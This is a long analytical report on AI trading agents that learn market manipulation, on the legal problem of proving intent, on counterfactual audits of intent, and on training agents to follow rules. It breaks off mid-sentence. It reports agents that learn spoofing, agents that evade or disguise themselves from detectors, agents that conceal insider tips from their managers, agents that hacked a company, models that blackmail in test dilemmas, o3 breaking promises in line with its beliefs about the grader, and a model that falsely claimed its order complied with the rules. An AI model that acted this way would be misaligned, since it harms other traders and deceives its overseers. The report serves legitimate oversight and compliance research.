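Training an agent only on profit gives it no incentive to hide manipulation, unless it also loses reward when a surveillance program catches it. Wang and Wellman, in *Market Manipulation*, simulated the contest between manipulator and detector in rounds. In each round, a program changed a spoofer's orders to resemble a market maker's, and a detector then trained on the changed orders.

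Each time, the existing detector recognized fewer than 1% of the newly disguised orders, but once it had trained on them, it recognized them all. The disguise also made the spoofer's orders less effective. After three rounds, they had only 22% of their original effect on the price, and the spoofer earned no more than a trader who made the same real purchases and sales without any false orders.

This is encouraging for surveillance, since a detector can make manipulation unprofitable even if it can't catch every case. But Wang and Wellman could label every false order because they had generated the orders themselves. A real exchange would first have to discover the new pattern, and the manipulator could profit in the meantime.

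### How far this applies to language models

All the learners above changed their strategies in response to profit. A language model that a customer connects to a brokerage account usually has fixed parameters, so a profitable false order doesn't make the next one more likely through the formula above. Unlike Byrd's agent, it has also been trained on text that describes spoofing and explains that it is illegal. This training may lead it to refuse, but could also enable it to spoof on the first attempt.

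Order size also matters. Byrd's agent placed bids of 750 shares or more, and smaller false orders drew less response from the fast traders. An agent with $2,000 can't noticeably shift the order book for a large company's stock, though it might for a thinly traded one. Social media posts, however, are free, and language models already write persuasive ones. The social media experiment, despite its weak statistics, may therefore describe the more realistic danger for retail agents that can also post.

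Profit can still shape a language model's trading less directly, such as when a developer trains the model further on trading results. Whether the model then learned to manipulate from profit alone would depend largely on the simulator. If the simulator only replays historical orders, no other trader can respond to a false bid, so the model can't learn that spoofing is profitable. But developers could infer little from tests in that simulator about what the model might learn once it traded against people and programs that do respond.

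An agent that keeps notes can also learn without any change to its parameters. If it writes "the price rose after I placed several large bids" and reads the note the next morning, it may place large bids again.

Selecting an agent by profit can have a similar effect to training it on profit. Suppose a developer tries 200 prompts in a live market and keeps the one that earned the most. If one of the prompts happened to make the agent place and cancel large orders, and other traders responded, that prompt has a better chance of being kept. The developer should therefore check the chosen agent's orders and posts for manipulation before releasing it, since that could be why it earned the most.

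## Where the law requires intent and what could replace it

Suppose a customer tells a trading agent to make as much money as it can, and the agent learns to place large orders that it cancels as soon as its small orders on the other side have filled. A person who did this deliberately would be spoofing. But the customer only asked for profit, and the agent can't commit a crime because the law doesn't treat it as a person. Under a rule that requires intent, it's possible that nobody has broken the law, even though other traders lost as much money as they would have to a human spoofer.

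### Which rules need a state of mind

Scienter is the legal term for the guilty state of mind that a claim requires. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) ranks the main types. Direct intent, the highest, means the result was the person's purpose. Oblique intent, which US law roughly equates with knowledge, covers side effects the person knows are practically certain. For example, someone who blows up a plane for the insurance money obliquely intends the passengers' deaths. Recklessness means consciously taking an unreasonable risk. Negligence means falling short of what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the defendant was thinking. Strict liability requires no guilty state of mind.

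| Rule | State of mind required |
|---|---|
| US spoofing ban for futures | Intent to cancel, at the moment of placing the order |
| US commodities fraud | Intent to defraud |
| US securities manipulation | Intent, along with a manipulative act |
| FINRA's rule on disruptive quoting | None stated |
| EU administrative rules on manipulation | Mostly none, because they look to the signal that the orders gave |
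| EU criminal rules on manipulation | Intent, although member states may go further |

The EU rows come from two laws. The Market Abuse Regulation lets supervisors impose fines for misleading signals, while a 2014 directive requires member states to treat manipulation as a crime at least when it is serious and intentional. The customer in the example above could therefore face a fine in the EU but probably not a conviction. In the US, the futures regulator would have trouble bringing even a civil spoofing case, because civil and criminal cases use the same definition of spoofing.

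Direct intent doesn't require wanting the result for its own sake. Ashton cites an English case in which a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The court found that he intended to corrupt an official, because the bribe was his means to a different end. Similarly, a spoofer who only wants a cheap purchase still intends the false order. The result doesn't have to be likely either. An assassin who kills a target from very far away intended the killing, even if the shot would probably have missed.

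### How prosecutors proved intent in *Coscia*

In 2011 the futures trader Michael Coscia made $1.4 million in about ten weeks with two programs he had commissioned. A jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud, and the trial court sentenced him to three years in prison. *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017), the appeals court's opinion upholding the conviction, describes one round of his copper trading. Coscia offered five contracts slightly above the market price and placed large bids at rising prices just below his offer, until someone bought the five. He then did the reverse, bidding for five contracts while offering 184, and bought at a lower price. The round took about two-thirds of a second, and his programs repeated it tens of thousands of times.

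Coscia argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders and that nothing tangible separated his intent from theirs. Ripple answered that lawful traders cancel only after some later event, while a spoofer never intends to let the order fill. But Coscia's programs also waited for events. They canceled a large order after a matter of milliseconds, after a partial fill, or once the small order had filled. Together, these conditions left almost no way for a large order to fill completely, whereas a market maker that cancels when the price moves leaves its order open to everyone until then.

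An auditor can apply the same idea to a trading agent by listing the conditions under which it cancels orders and checking whether those orders could still realistically be filled. In a hand-written program, the conditions are in the code. For a learned strategy or a language model, the auditor has to estimate them by testing the agent in many simulated situations.

The rest of the proof would also change if nobody had designed the strategy:

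| Evidence against Coscia | Equivalent for a strategy that nobody designed |
|---|---|
| The programmer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia wanted the program to act "like a decoy" | The developer can describe only the reward or the prompt |
| The code canceled large orders when they risked filling | Estimates from simulated situations |
| On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of his small orders filled, but only 0.08% of his large ones | The same statistics |
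| Only 0.57% of his large orders lasted over a second, against 65% for other high-frequency traders | The same statistics |
| His average order was about 16 times the size of his average trade, against at most 2.6 times for others | The same statistics |
| Asked why only the large orders had these cancellation rules, Coscia first said it was just programmed that way, and at trial cited lower risk | The agent's reasoning trace or later answers |

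Ripple stressed that no single piece of evidence necessarily proves spoofing and that the jury could consider the evidence as a whole. Coscia had commissioned the program, so evidence that it avoided fills on its large orders was also evidence about him. If an agent found the strategy by itself, most of the same statistics would be available, but they would be evidence only that the agent avoids those fills, not of what its customer wanted.

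These statistics also require a long record. Suppose an honest agent's large orders each have an independent 20% chance of being filled. Ten in a row would go unfilled about 11% of the time, so ten cancellations prove little. For 30 in a row, the chance falls to about 0.1%. Coscia's programs placed more than 450,000 large orders, but a retail customer's agent may not place 30 in a year.

### The dispute over manipulation law

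Legal scholars and practitioners mostly agree that agents make intent harder to prove, but they disagree about how much of the law has to change. Rauterberg (2025), in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*, calls the problem serious and imminent, drawing on research with Michael Barr, Megan Shearer and Michael Wellman. In their simulated market, an agent traded shares while also holding a contract whose value depended on the volume-weighted average price. Under each of two learning methods, an agent rewarded only for profit learned to trade heavily at a loss, which moved the average price and earned it more on the contract than it lost on the trades.

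Suppose an agent has a contract to sell 100,000 shares at the day's average price. It loses $1,000 by overpaying for shares in the market, but its purchases raise the average by five cents, so it gains $5,000 on the contract. All the orders are real and get filled, so no order-pattern test for spoofing would raise an alert. Only the purpose distinguishes this from an expensive but honest purchase. Rauterberg thinks a person who did this intentionally would plausibly have committed manipulation. For agents, Rauterberg favors relying less on intent and severe punishment after the fact, and more on supervision, advance rules and lighter sanctions.

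Azzutti (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, reaches a related conclusion about the EU, where intent already matters less. Azzutti distinguishes a person consciously misusing an AI system from a system manipulating by itself, and finds EU law too uncertain and fragmented to deter the latter. Azzutti proposes a definition of manipulation centered on harm, combined with several layers of criminal and administrative liability. This call for reform within the EU suggests that copying the EU's wording into US law wouldn't be enough to solve the problem.

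Peterson and Nolette (2025), writing on Mondaq, give the clearest example of a crime for which it is hard to convict anyone. A small trading firm trains an agent to maximize returns and programs it not to violate securities law, but its training material includes a version of the US Code from before Congress banned spoofing. The agent therefore treats spoofing as legal and does it widely. Nobody at the firm knew, so the employees were at worst negligent, which isn't enough for a conviction. Convicting the firm is also difficult because corporate criminal liability depends on the wrongful intent of particular employees.

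The outdated statute is a slightly odd detail, since current models can describe the spoofing ban from memory. The example would also work with an agent that knew the law and spoofed anyway, because the gap exists when no person is guilty. Peterson and Nolette expect prosecutors to turn to civil claims until the law changes, and suggest that legislatures could lower the intent requirement to negligence or remove it for some offenses.

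In Davis Polk's series *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026), partner Joseph Hall argues that the system of liability depends on tracing conduct to people and judging their intent and control. He considers manipulation law especially exposed because it assumes an actor who means to mislead the market. Hall wants Congress to act promptly instead of leaving regulators to enforce by trial and error, as they did with crypto. The law professor Tom Lin prefers enforcement, partly because he thinks legislation can't keep up with the technology, according to The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation*. Lin wants regulators to seek heavier penalties for AI-related misconduct but show leniency to firms that tried to prevent it. Critics worry that firms would receive uneven penalties for the same violation, and Lin accepts that regulators would need to publish clear guidance.

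### How far existing law reaches

The opposing view is that the law already works because some person always chose the goal, deployed the agent or ignored a warning. This is a good argument in many cases. In April 2023 the heads of four US federal agencies declared that existing legal authorities apply to AI as they do to other practices, but none of those agencies regulates trading on stock or futures markets, and the statement predates retail trading agents by three years.

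Intent is easiest to prove when a customer tells an agent to spoof. The agent is then a tool, as Coscia's programs were, and the instruction is better evidence of intent than Park's testimony. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises financial institutions to document what users intended and to audit their algorithms' trading regularly. Such records would expose customers who meant to spoof and protect those who did not.

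A customer who discovers the spoofing and lets it continue also faces legal risk. After an alert that explains what the agent is doing, the customer can hardly claim that further false orders were accidental. Deliberately avoiding finding out may not help, since courts sometimes treat willful blindness to a fact as knowledge of it. But knowledge may not be enough for spoofing, because the statute requires an intent to cancel, and a customer who knows the agent cancels orders may still not care whether it does.

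A lawsuit over a different kind of misconduct relies on a similar argument about ignored warnings. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without any human instruction to do so. A public-interest nonprofit sued in California, alleging that OpenAI had failed to rein in hundreds of agents that it knew were misbehaving (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). The nonprofit argues that a developer is responsible for what its agents do, while OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Even a win for the nonprofit would not establish scienter in a manipulation case. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Hall asks what could replace scienter if agents did something similar to a financial market.

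Existing law is weakest when the customer asked for profit, had no particular reason to expect spoofing and never looked at the orders. Ashton explains that the usual rules on accomplices don't help because a person can be guilty of assisting or encouraging a crime only if someone else commits it, and an AI agent can't commit a crime.

Requiring intent gives firms a reason not to test their agents. If a firm's tests find spoofing and it doesn't act, a prosecutor can use that knowledge against it. Not testing is safer for the firm unless a court finds willful blindness. Any replacement for intent should at least make testing the better choice.

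### Four possible replacements

The proposals above include four ways to assign liability without proving that a person intended the manipulation. The table applies each of them to three firms. The first deployed an agent without testing it, and the second tested and monitored its agent carefully, but both agents learned to spoof. The third firm runs the honest market maker from the earlier example, which offered 40 lots, bought 2 and canceled the offer when news arrived.

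| Basis for liability | Untested spoofing agent | Carefully tested spoofing agent | Honest market maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm or effect on the market | Liable | Liable | Liable if the order moved the price |
| Recklessness in deployment | Liable if the firm knew of the risk | Not liable | Not liable |
| Objective standard of conduct | Liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| The agent's purpose, attributed to the firm | Liable | Liable | Not liable |

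A standard based on harm would cover every agent whose false orders worked, regardless of its state of mind. But the market maker's 40 lots affected the price exactly as a false order would. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues generally that preventing harm is not enough, because intent sometimes defines what is wrong with an act. Canceling an order is one of the clearest examples. If market makers were liable for every canceled order that moved a price, they would presumably show smaller orders, and everyone else would find it harder to trade.

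Harm is also difficult to measure. In the experiments that Rauterberg describes, the other traders were better off in total when the agent manipulated the average price, because the agent lost money to them. The manipulation harmed people outside the market whose contracts depended on that average. A regulator who measured harm only among the traders would have found the manipulation beneficial. A harm standard would also miss a false order that failed to move the price, even though the US spoofing ban covers such orders.

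A recklessness standard avoids punishing honest market makers, and it fits a developer who trains an agent on profit in a market that reacts to its orders. Experiments like Byrd's have made the risk of learned spoofing well known, so such a developer can't easily claim to be unaware of it, but a retail customer who picks a model from a menu can. Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, at least in the UK version that Ashton discusses, so the standard still rewards ignorance, though less than the current law does. Adopting it would also require amending US futures law, since the CFTC has said that recklessness isn't enough for spoofing.

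An objective standard removes the reward for ignorance because liability depends on what a reasonable firm would have done. The US Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in December 2023, took this approach. It would have made anyone who deployed an AI system liable for the system's securities violations, without proof of scienter, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. Rauterberg describes this as close to a negligence standard. Under EU law, a person who spreads false information about a security can already be liable if they ought to have known it was false.

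The weakness of this standard is that "reasonable steps" has no fixed meaning. Once an agent has spoofed, almost any testing looks inadequate, so a court could hold a careful small firm liable for skipping a test that only a large firm could afford. A court could also clear a firm because its paperwork was excellent, even though its agent had spoofed all year. A specification would help with both problems, because a court could ask whether the firm had tested the agent against it and acted on the results.

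The remaining option is to treat an agent's purpose as its firm's purpose, much as the law now attributes an employee's wrongful intent to a company. Only this option of the four holds the carefully tested agent's firm liable without also catching the market maker. It seems harsh on that firm, but the firm kept the profits while other traders bore the losses. Attribution would be an unfair basis for prison, and Peterson and Nolette note that due process generally rules out serious criminal penalties without personal blame. It is easier to defend as a basis for making the firm return profits or pay a civil penalty. Someone would still have to decide whether "the firm" is the customer, the broker or the model's developer, which depends partly on who had to supervise the agent.

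A combination of remedies would probably work best. The law could make a firm give up whatever its agent gained from purposeful manipulation, penalize the firm only if it hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent it, and expose the firm to criminal charges only if a person intended the manipulation. Firms would then have good reason to test their agents, and honest market makers could keep canceling orders. But making a firm return the profits would still require establishing what its agent's order was for.

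### Testing what an order was for

Peterson and Nolette doubt that anyone can establish an agent's purpose, because its decision process is mostly opaque. That is a good reason not to rely on inspecting its internal workings. But an auditor can put an agent back in the same situation with one fact changed, which prosecutors couldn't do with Coscia.

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) bases its definition of intention on this kind of comparison. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have taken the action had the action made no difference to that outcome. The definition assumes that the agent assigns probabilities to the consequences of each action, values each result and chooses the action with the highest expected value.

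The test is whether the agent would still have placed the 40-lot sell order if the order couldn't move the price. Suppose the order raises the chance of buying 2 lots at $50.00 from 20% to 80%. Buying at that price saves $2, so the order's effect on the price is worth 60% of $2, or $1.20. The spoofer doesn't want to sell 4,000 shares, and the risk of having to sell them costs it $0.50 on average. The market maker does want to sell, and the chance of doing so is worth $6.00 after allowing for the risk of sudden news.

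| Expected value of placing the order | Spoofer | Market maker |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the price | +$1.20 | +$1.20 |
| Chance that the 40 lots sell | −$0.50 | +$6.00 |
| Total | +$0.70 | +$7.20 |
| Total if the order can't move the price | −$0.50 | +$6.00 |

Both traders place the order in the real market, but only the market maker would place it if it couldn't move the price. The test therefore distinguishes two traders with identical order records. It also works on the contract scheme from Rauterberg's experiments, since an agent trading at a loss to shift the average price would have no reason to do so if it couldn't move the average.

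The simple test fails when an agent has two motives and either would be enough for it to act. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of Louis, who wants two people dead and plants a bomb at the table where they are having lunch. Louis would have planted it for either victim alone, so under the simple test he intended neither death. Under their full definition, an agent intends the smallest set of outcomes that would leave it with no reason to act if they were going to happen anyway. Louis would have had no reason to plant the bomb if both victims were going to die regardless, so he intended both deaths.

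Under this correction, an honest market maker would fail the test merely because its order had a convenient side effect. Suppose placing the order costs 20 cents in fees. If the market maker could get the benefit of the sale without the order, it would still place the order, because the effect on the price is worth a dollar more than the fee. It would skip the order only if it could get both benefits without it. Under the full definition, it therefore intended both to sell its shares and to move the price.

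For spoofing, the simple version seems better, along with a separate question about whether the trader wants the order filled, because the US statute concerns the intent to cancel. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define the intended result as the one with the highest expected value among those the agent considers possible. A spoofer does best if the 40 lots never sell, whereas a market maker does best if they do. A trader who likes the effect on the price but would also be glad to sell isn't spoofing under this test, though the trader might still be manipulating the market under a broader rule.

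The result also depends on which alternatives the agent's action is compared with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use a set of reference actions, and show that changing the set can change what the agent counts as intending under their definition. If the alternative is placing no order, the market maker's purpose in displaying its 40-lot order is to sell. But many exchanges let traders hide most of an order's size. If the alternative is a hidden order for the same 40 lots, the market maker's reason for displaying them must have something to do with how others react, although it may only want to attract a buyer. A specification should fix the reference action in advance, probably as placing no order, so that a firm can't choose whichever comparison clears its agent.

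*Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) proposes adding foreseen side effects to formal definitions of this kind. That makes sense for the bomb on the plane but would be a mistake for spoofing. A market maker that offers the same 10 lots on four exchanges knows it will almost certainly cancel most of those orders, so it would obliquely intend the cancellations. Anyone who places a very large order also knows it may move the price. A specification for trading agents should therefore test for direct intent.

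### Running the test on an agent

With a language model, the auditor can edit the saved context and rerun it, as in the test for front-running. In one version, the auditor changes the text so that the exchange hides the agent's orders from other traders until they fill. Hidden orders can still trade, so an agent that wants to sell has little reason to change its plan. If the agent offers 40 lots in 90 of 100 runs with the original text but in only 5 of 100 with hidden orders, it probably made the offer for other traders to see. Another version could include a buyer ready to take all 40 lots at once. An agent that wants to sell should trade with this buyer, while a spoofer should withdraw its offer.

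These results can be misleading. The model might detect from the edit that it is being tested, or it might change its behavior because it associates hidden orders with something else in its training. The auditor should therefore also try harmless edits of similar length to measure how much the agent's orders vary anyway. The test is too slow to run before every order, so it is better suited to investigating alerts and checking an agent before release.

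Programs like Byrd's spoofing agent need a different procedure. Ashton points out that model-free learners, which include programs trained with Q-learning, may not predict the results of their actions. Such a program has learned only that placing a large order in a certain situation tends to be profitable. If the auditor makes the simulated traders ignore the program's displayed orders, it will keep placing them anyway, and the test will wrongly clear it. The auditor has to train a new copy from scratch in a market where nobody reacts to displayed orders. If the copy never learns to place large orders and cancel them, the original probably learned to do so because the orders affected other traders.

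It's debatable whether this counts as intent. One objection is that a program acting from habit resembles a person acting automatically, who may not be acting intentionally in law. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* compares such programs to fast, habitual human thinking. A specification can avoid the question by forbidding orders that fail the test without calling them intentional, but a court that wanted to attribute the agent's purpose to its firm would have to answer it.

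### Reasoning traces as evidence

If a language model's reasoning trace contains "a large sell order should push the price down, and I can cancel it after I buy", it is evidence of intent about as direct as Park's testimony about decoys. Ashton quotes an English trial judge who told a jury that they couldn't take the top off a man's head and look at his intent, and replies that people can look inside an algorithm. A reasoning trace seems to let them do this, but it is text the model generated and may leave out whatever actually determined the order.

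An explicit plan to deceive is therefore much stronger evidence than an innocent explanation. Even an apparent admission can be misread, though. If an agent wrote "canceling now would look like spoofing, so I'll leave the order open", a program that searches traces for the word "spoofing" would flag the agent even though it was complying. The absence of a stated motive means very little. In the insider-trading experiments, most of the agents that traded on the tip concealed it when they reported to their managers, and an agent could also leave a motive out of its trace. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that visible reasoning is becoming less reliable for overseeing frontier models.

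A trace can also be evidence of what a person knew. If the broker's app displayed the plan and the customer read it, the customer knew what the agent was doing, and a court could consider that knowledge without a theory of machine intent. A trace that stayed on the model company's servers isn't evidence of what the customer knew.

An auditor can learn more from a trace by treating it as a claim to test. Suppose the agent wrote in its trace for the 40-lot order that it owned too many shares and wanted to sell some. The auditor can check whether the account held a surplus, then rerun the agent with that surplus removed from the text. If the agent still offers 40 lots in most runs, the surplus wasn't the reason.

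## Training agents to follow the rules

Other traders may lose money to an agent's order before an auditor establishes what the order was for. A developer can try to prevent such orders by putting the rules in the agent's prompt or by training it to follow them. None of the studies reviewed here trained a frontier language model on market-conduct rules, so the evidence comes from models that were only given the rules in a prompt, from alignment training on other subjects, and from small trading programs that don't use language.

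### Rules in the prompt

The simplest method adds the rules to the text that the model reads before each decision and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A broker can update the text on the day a rule changes. It can also give the rules to an agent that a customer connects from outside, by writing them into the description of the broker's order tool. But the model then has to weigh the rules against everything else in the prompt, including the customer's request for profit.

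The trader experiment in *ReguSim* measured how often current models break rules they have just read. In each session, a model started with $100,000 and made 30 decisions over ten simulated days. Before each decision, the model read the market's rules, the current price and its holdings. One set of rules, based on mainland China's exchanges, prohibited short selling (selling borrowed shares), trading at a price more than 10% from the previous close, and reselling shares on the day of purchase. To test the price limit, the experiment raised the price by about 15% on day 4 and lowered it by about 15% on day 7. A program rejected any order that broke a rule or that the account couldn't cover.

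The 30 conditions combined five sets of rules, three objectives and two personas, one conservative and one aggressive. The objectives were to earn good returns within the rules, to "push every boundary" for a bonus, and to profit without detection.

| Model | Orders rejected | Rejected for breaking a market rule | Sessions without any order | Orders rejected, leaving out those sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
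| GPT-6 Astra | 8.9% | 8.0% | 42.5% | About 15% |
| Claude Fable | 11.5% | 11.5% | 10.7% | About 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 18.9% | 11.8% | 17.2% | About 23% |

Astra looks the most compliant in the first column because it never traded in 42.5% of its sessions, and a session without orders counts as having no rejections. The last column corrects for this by dividing the first by the share of sessions with at least one order, and there Astra did slightly worse than Claude Fable. The corrected figures don't measure skill alone either, since Astra may have traded mostly in the most tempting conditions. Kimi finished only 77% of its sessions, so its true rate over all planned sessions could be from 14% to 37%.

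The persona seems to affect the rejection rate a lot. Astra's rate was 3.2% with the conservative persona and 14.6% with the aggressive one, and Kimi's rose from 9.0% to 28.8%. The price paths and amounts traded also differed between the two personas, so the persona may not explain the whole gap. Still, a customer who tells an agent to be aggressive could weaken its compliance without mentioning any rule.

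Some rejections occurred because the standard prompt left out facts such as how many shares the account had bought that day. When the prompt included these facts, the rejection rates were 7.8% for Astra and 12.3% for Claude Fable, so the missing facts probably explain few of the rejections.

DeepSeek V4 Pro failed more clearly in an earlier run. The stock had closed at $102.30 and was now trading at $118.10, but the 10% limit allowed trades only up to $112.53. The model wrote that the stock had risen 15.4%, "far exceeding the 10% daily band". It then tried to sell 900 shares at $118.10 and stated that the order complied with all the rules. The order also broke the resale rule, but the prompt lacked the information needed to detect that. The model did have the price limit and the relevant numbers, and it placed the order after correctly concluding that the price was over the limit, so adding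 more rule text would hardly have helped.

### Fine-tuning on rules and their reasons

Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters by training it on more text. A developer could write thousands of documents about the spoofing rules, or thousands of conversations in which an agent handles orders properly, and train the model to predict that text. This increases the probability the model assigns to the examples, regardless of trading profit. The main risk is that the model learns to handle situations like the examples without learning the principle behind them.

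In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found this problem when they tried to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 transcripts of very similar dilemmas, in which the assistant always behaved well, reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant's answers in the training data also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

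In a smaller dataset, users described their own dilemmas and asked for advice, and the assistant answered in line with Anthropic's constitution. Training on about 3 million tokens (word fragments) of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas that resembled the test. The advice also improved the model's results on a broader audit of misbehavior. Training on test-like dilemmas did not improve results on audits it hadn't targeted, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misbehavior harder to detect without making it much rarer.

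A developer who trained an agent on hundreds of variants of the 40-lot order might therefore get an agent that passes tests about 40-lot orders but few others. The developer would probably do better to include conversations in which a trader asks whether they may cancel an offer after buying on the other side, and the assistant explains that other traders set their prices based on the orders they see. The developer should then test the agent on something the training data didn't cover, such as social media posts that move a price.

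In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) studied how the wording of a specification affects what a model learns. They first trained models on documents discussing the specification and then on examples of good behavior. For one Qwen model, the two stages together cut the rate of harmful actions in a similar set of dilemmas from 68% to 5%, and neither stage alone came close to that.

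The same study also compared three specifications that shared the same five rules. One contained only the rules, another explained the reasons for them, and the third replaced the reasons with more detailed subrules of the same length. Both longer versions reduced harmful behavior. Models trained on the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted their own safety policies to justify a harmful action. For the same Qwen model, the rate was 20% with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons.

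FINRA's layering rule can be misread in the same way. An agent that knew only the list of facts might decide that a single large false order is fine, because the list refers to multiple orders. An agent that also knew why false orders harm other traders would find this harder to justify. But many market rules are partly arbitrary. No principle explains why a block is 10,000 shares and not 9,000. An exact subrule or a separate program is more useful than an explanation for thresholds like this.

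It isn't clear how well these results would carry over to trading. Most of what a model reads about blackmail in its original training condemns it, whereas canceling an order is usually lawful and becomes spoofing only in a particular context. A model with good character may still be unable to tell lawful cancellations from spoofing. The gains Kutasov and colleagues measured survived later reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behavior. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards when training encourages it, as training on trading profit could.

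What an agent learns through fine-tuning also goes out of date. If the SEC rescinds Rule 611, an agent trained on it may keep avoiding trade-throughs that have become lawful. Kurshan and colleagues propose building a separate compliance component for each law and jurisdiction, so that a firm can replace one without changing the underlying model. The firm could also use the new component to retrain the model through reinforcement learning.

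### Rewards scored against written rules

In this kind of reinforcement learning, a grader scores the agent's behavior after each training episode, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The developer can combine the score with profit. The grader is often another language model, which reads the written rule, the order record and perhaps the agent's explanation. It can apply standards that no test of order patterns captures, such as whether a post about a stock was misleading.

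The agent learns from the grader's judgment of its behavior, and that judgment may be wrong. Kutasov and colleagues tried selecting their training examples with the model that scored Claude's answers during reinforcement learning. The results were even worse than with the 10,000 transcripts, apparently because the scoring model was itself poor at judging how to behave in these dilemmas. If the grader can read the agent's explanation, a more persuasive explanation can raise the score without any change in the orders. Such a grader could reward text like DeepSeek's statement that its sale complied with the rules.

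An agent trained with an accurate grader might avoid spoofing because it has learned the rule or because it expects the grader to penalize spoofing, and its orders during training would be the same in both cases. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues found a way to distinguish the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

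Each copy then promised a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool and faced a task that it could finish only by using that tool. A model whose behavior depended only on its promise would act the same way in both cases.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
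| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version mostly did whatever it believed the grader rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the study, reports the same pattern on a test closer to financial compliance, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

These versions of o3 had no safety training, so a released model might do better. But Højmark and colleagues point out that safety training could fail in the same way. When a developer penalizes a model of this kind for misbehaving, the model may only update its belief about what earns a reward. A trading agent could learn from the penalties that graders check for layering in stocks, but still layer orders in futures if it thinks nobody checks there.

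A developer could look for this by adapting the experiment. They would train two copies of the agent on invented documents, one on documents in which the compliance grader reviews only stock orders, and the other on documents in which it reviews only futures orders. An agent that follows the rule wouldn't spoof in either market, while one that only tries to satisfy the grader would spoof in whichever market it believed was unreviewed.

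### Constraints and penalties

A developer can also treat compliance as a limit on the search for profit. This is constrained reinforcement learning, and it requires a numerical cost for each violation. The agent must solve this problem:

*maximize E[profit], subject to E[costᵢ] ≤ limitᵢ for every rule i*

E stands for the average over many trading sessions. If rule 1 prohibits self-matches, cost₁ could be the number of self-matches in a session and limit₁ could be zero. A common way to solve the problem is to turn each limit into a penalty:

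*maximize E[profit] − Σ λᵢ × (E[costᵢ] − limitᵢ), with every λᵢ ≥ 0*

Here λᵢ is the penalty per unit of violation. The training program can raise λᵢ while the agent exceeds the limit and lower it when the agent is below the limit.

Limits on the average number of violations are a poor fit for some conduct rules. An agent limited to an average of one violation a day could commit none for 99 days and 100 on the next, yet the CFTC can treat a single instance of spoofing as a violation. A limit of zero avoids this, but only if the program can count violations correctly. If it relies on a detector that catches 3% of spoofing, an average of one detected violation a day means about 33 real ones.

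The same detector also weakens the penalty. If one cycle of spoofing earns the agent $5 and each detected cycle carries a $100 penalty, a 3% detection rate makes the average penalty $3 per cycle. The agent still makes $2 per cycle and learns to continue. The penalty has to exceed $5 ÷ 0.03, or about $167, to make spoofing unprofitable.

Raising the penalty that far can make honest trading unprofitable. Suppose an honest cycle earns $1 and the detector wrongly flags 1% of honest cycles. A $170 penalty then costs an honest cycle $1.70 on average, leaving a loss of 70 cents, while a manipulative cycle loses only 10 cents. The agent does best by not trading at all. A penalty could stop the manipulation and keep honest trading profitable only if the detector flagged fewer than 0.6% of honest cycles.

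### How penalties can teach avoidance

Suppose the developer lowers the detector's false-alert rate and sets the penalty at $200. During training, the agent tries the manipulative cycle with smaller orders. This version earns $4, and the detector catches it only 0.5% of the time.

| Strategy | Profit before penalty | Average penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original manipulation | $5 | $6 | −$1 |
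| Manipulation with smaller orders | $4 | $1 | +$3 |
| Honest trading, with no false alerts | $1 | $0 | +$1 |

The agent learns the second strategy. Every cycle is still manipulative, but detected violations over 1,000 cycles fall from 30 to 5, which looks like a large improvement in compliance. The agent can learn this without understanding that a detector exists, as long as it tries enough variations, because the ones the detector misses earn more.

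Avoiding detection can leave the agent worse off, as it did Wang and Wellman's disguised spoofer, but a developer can't count on this. The developer also shouldn't measure success with the detector used in training. A second detector that works differently and never affects the reward would give a fairer estimate of how much manipulation remains. If the developer later adds it to the reward to fix whatever it finds, the next test will need a third detector.

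### Byrd's recognizer as a training signal

Byrd tried this kind of training on the agent that had learned to spoof from profit alone. The recognizer's spoofing score, from 0 to 1, now guided the learning in one of two ways. The first reduced the reward for closing a profitable position:

*adjusted reward = reward × (1 − spoofing score)*

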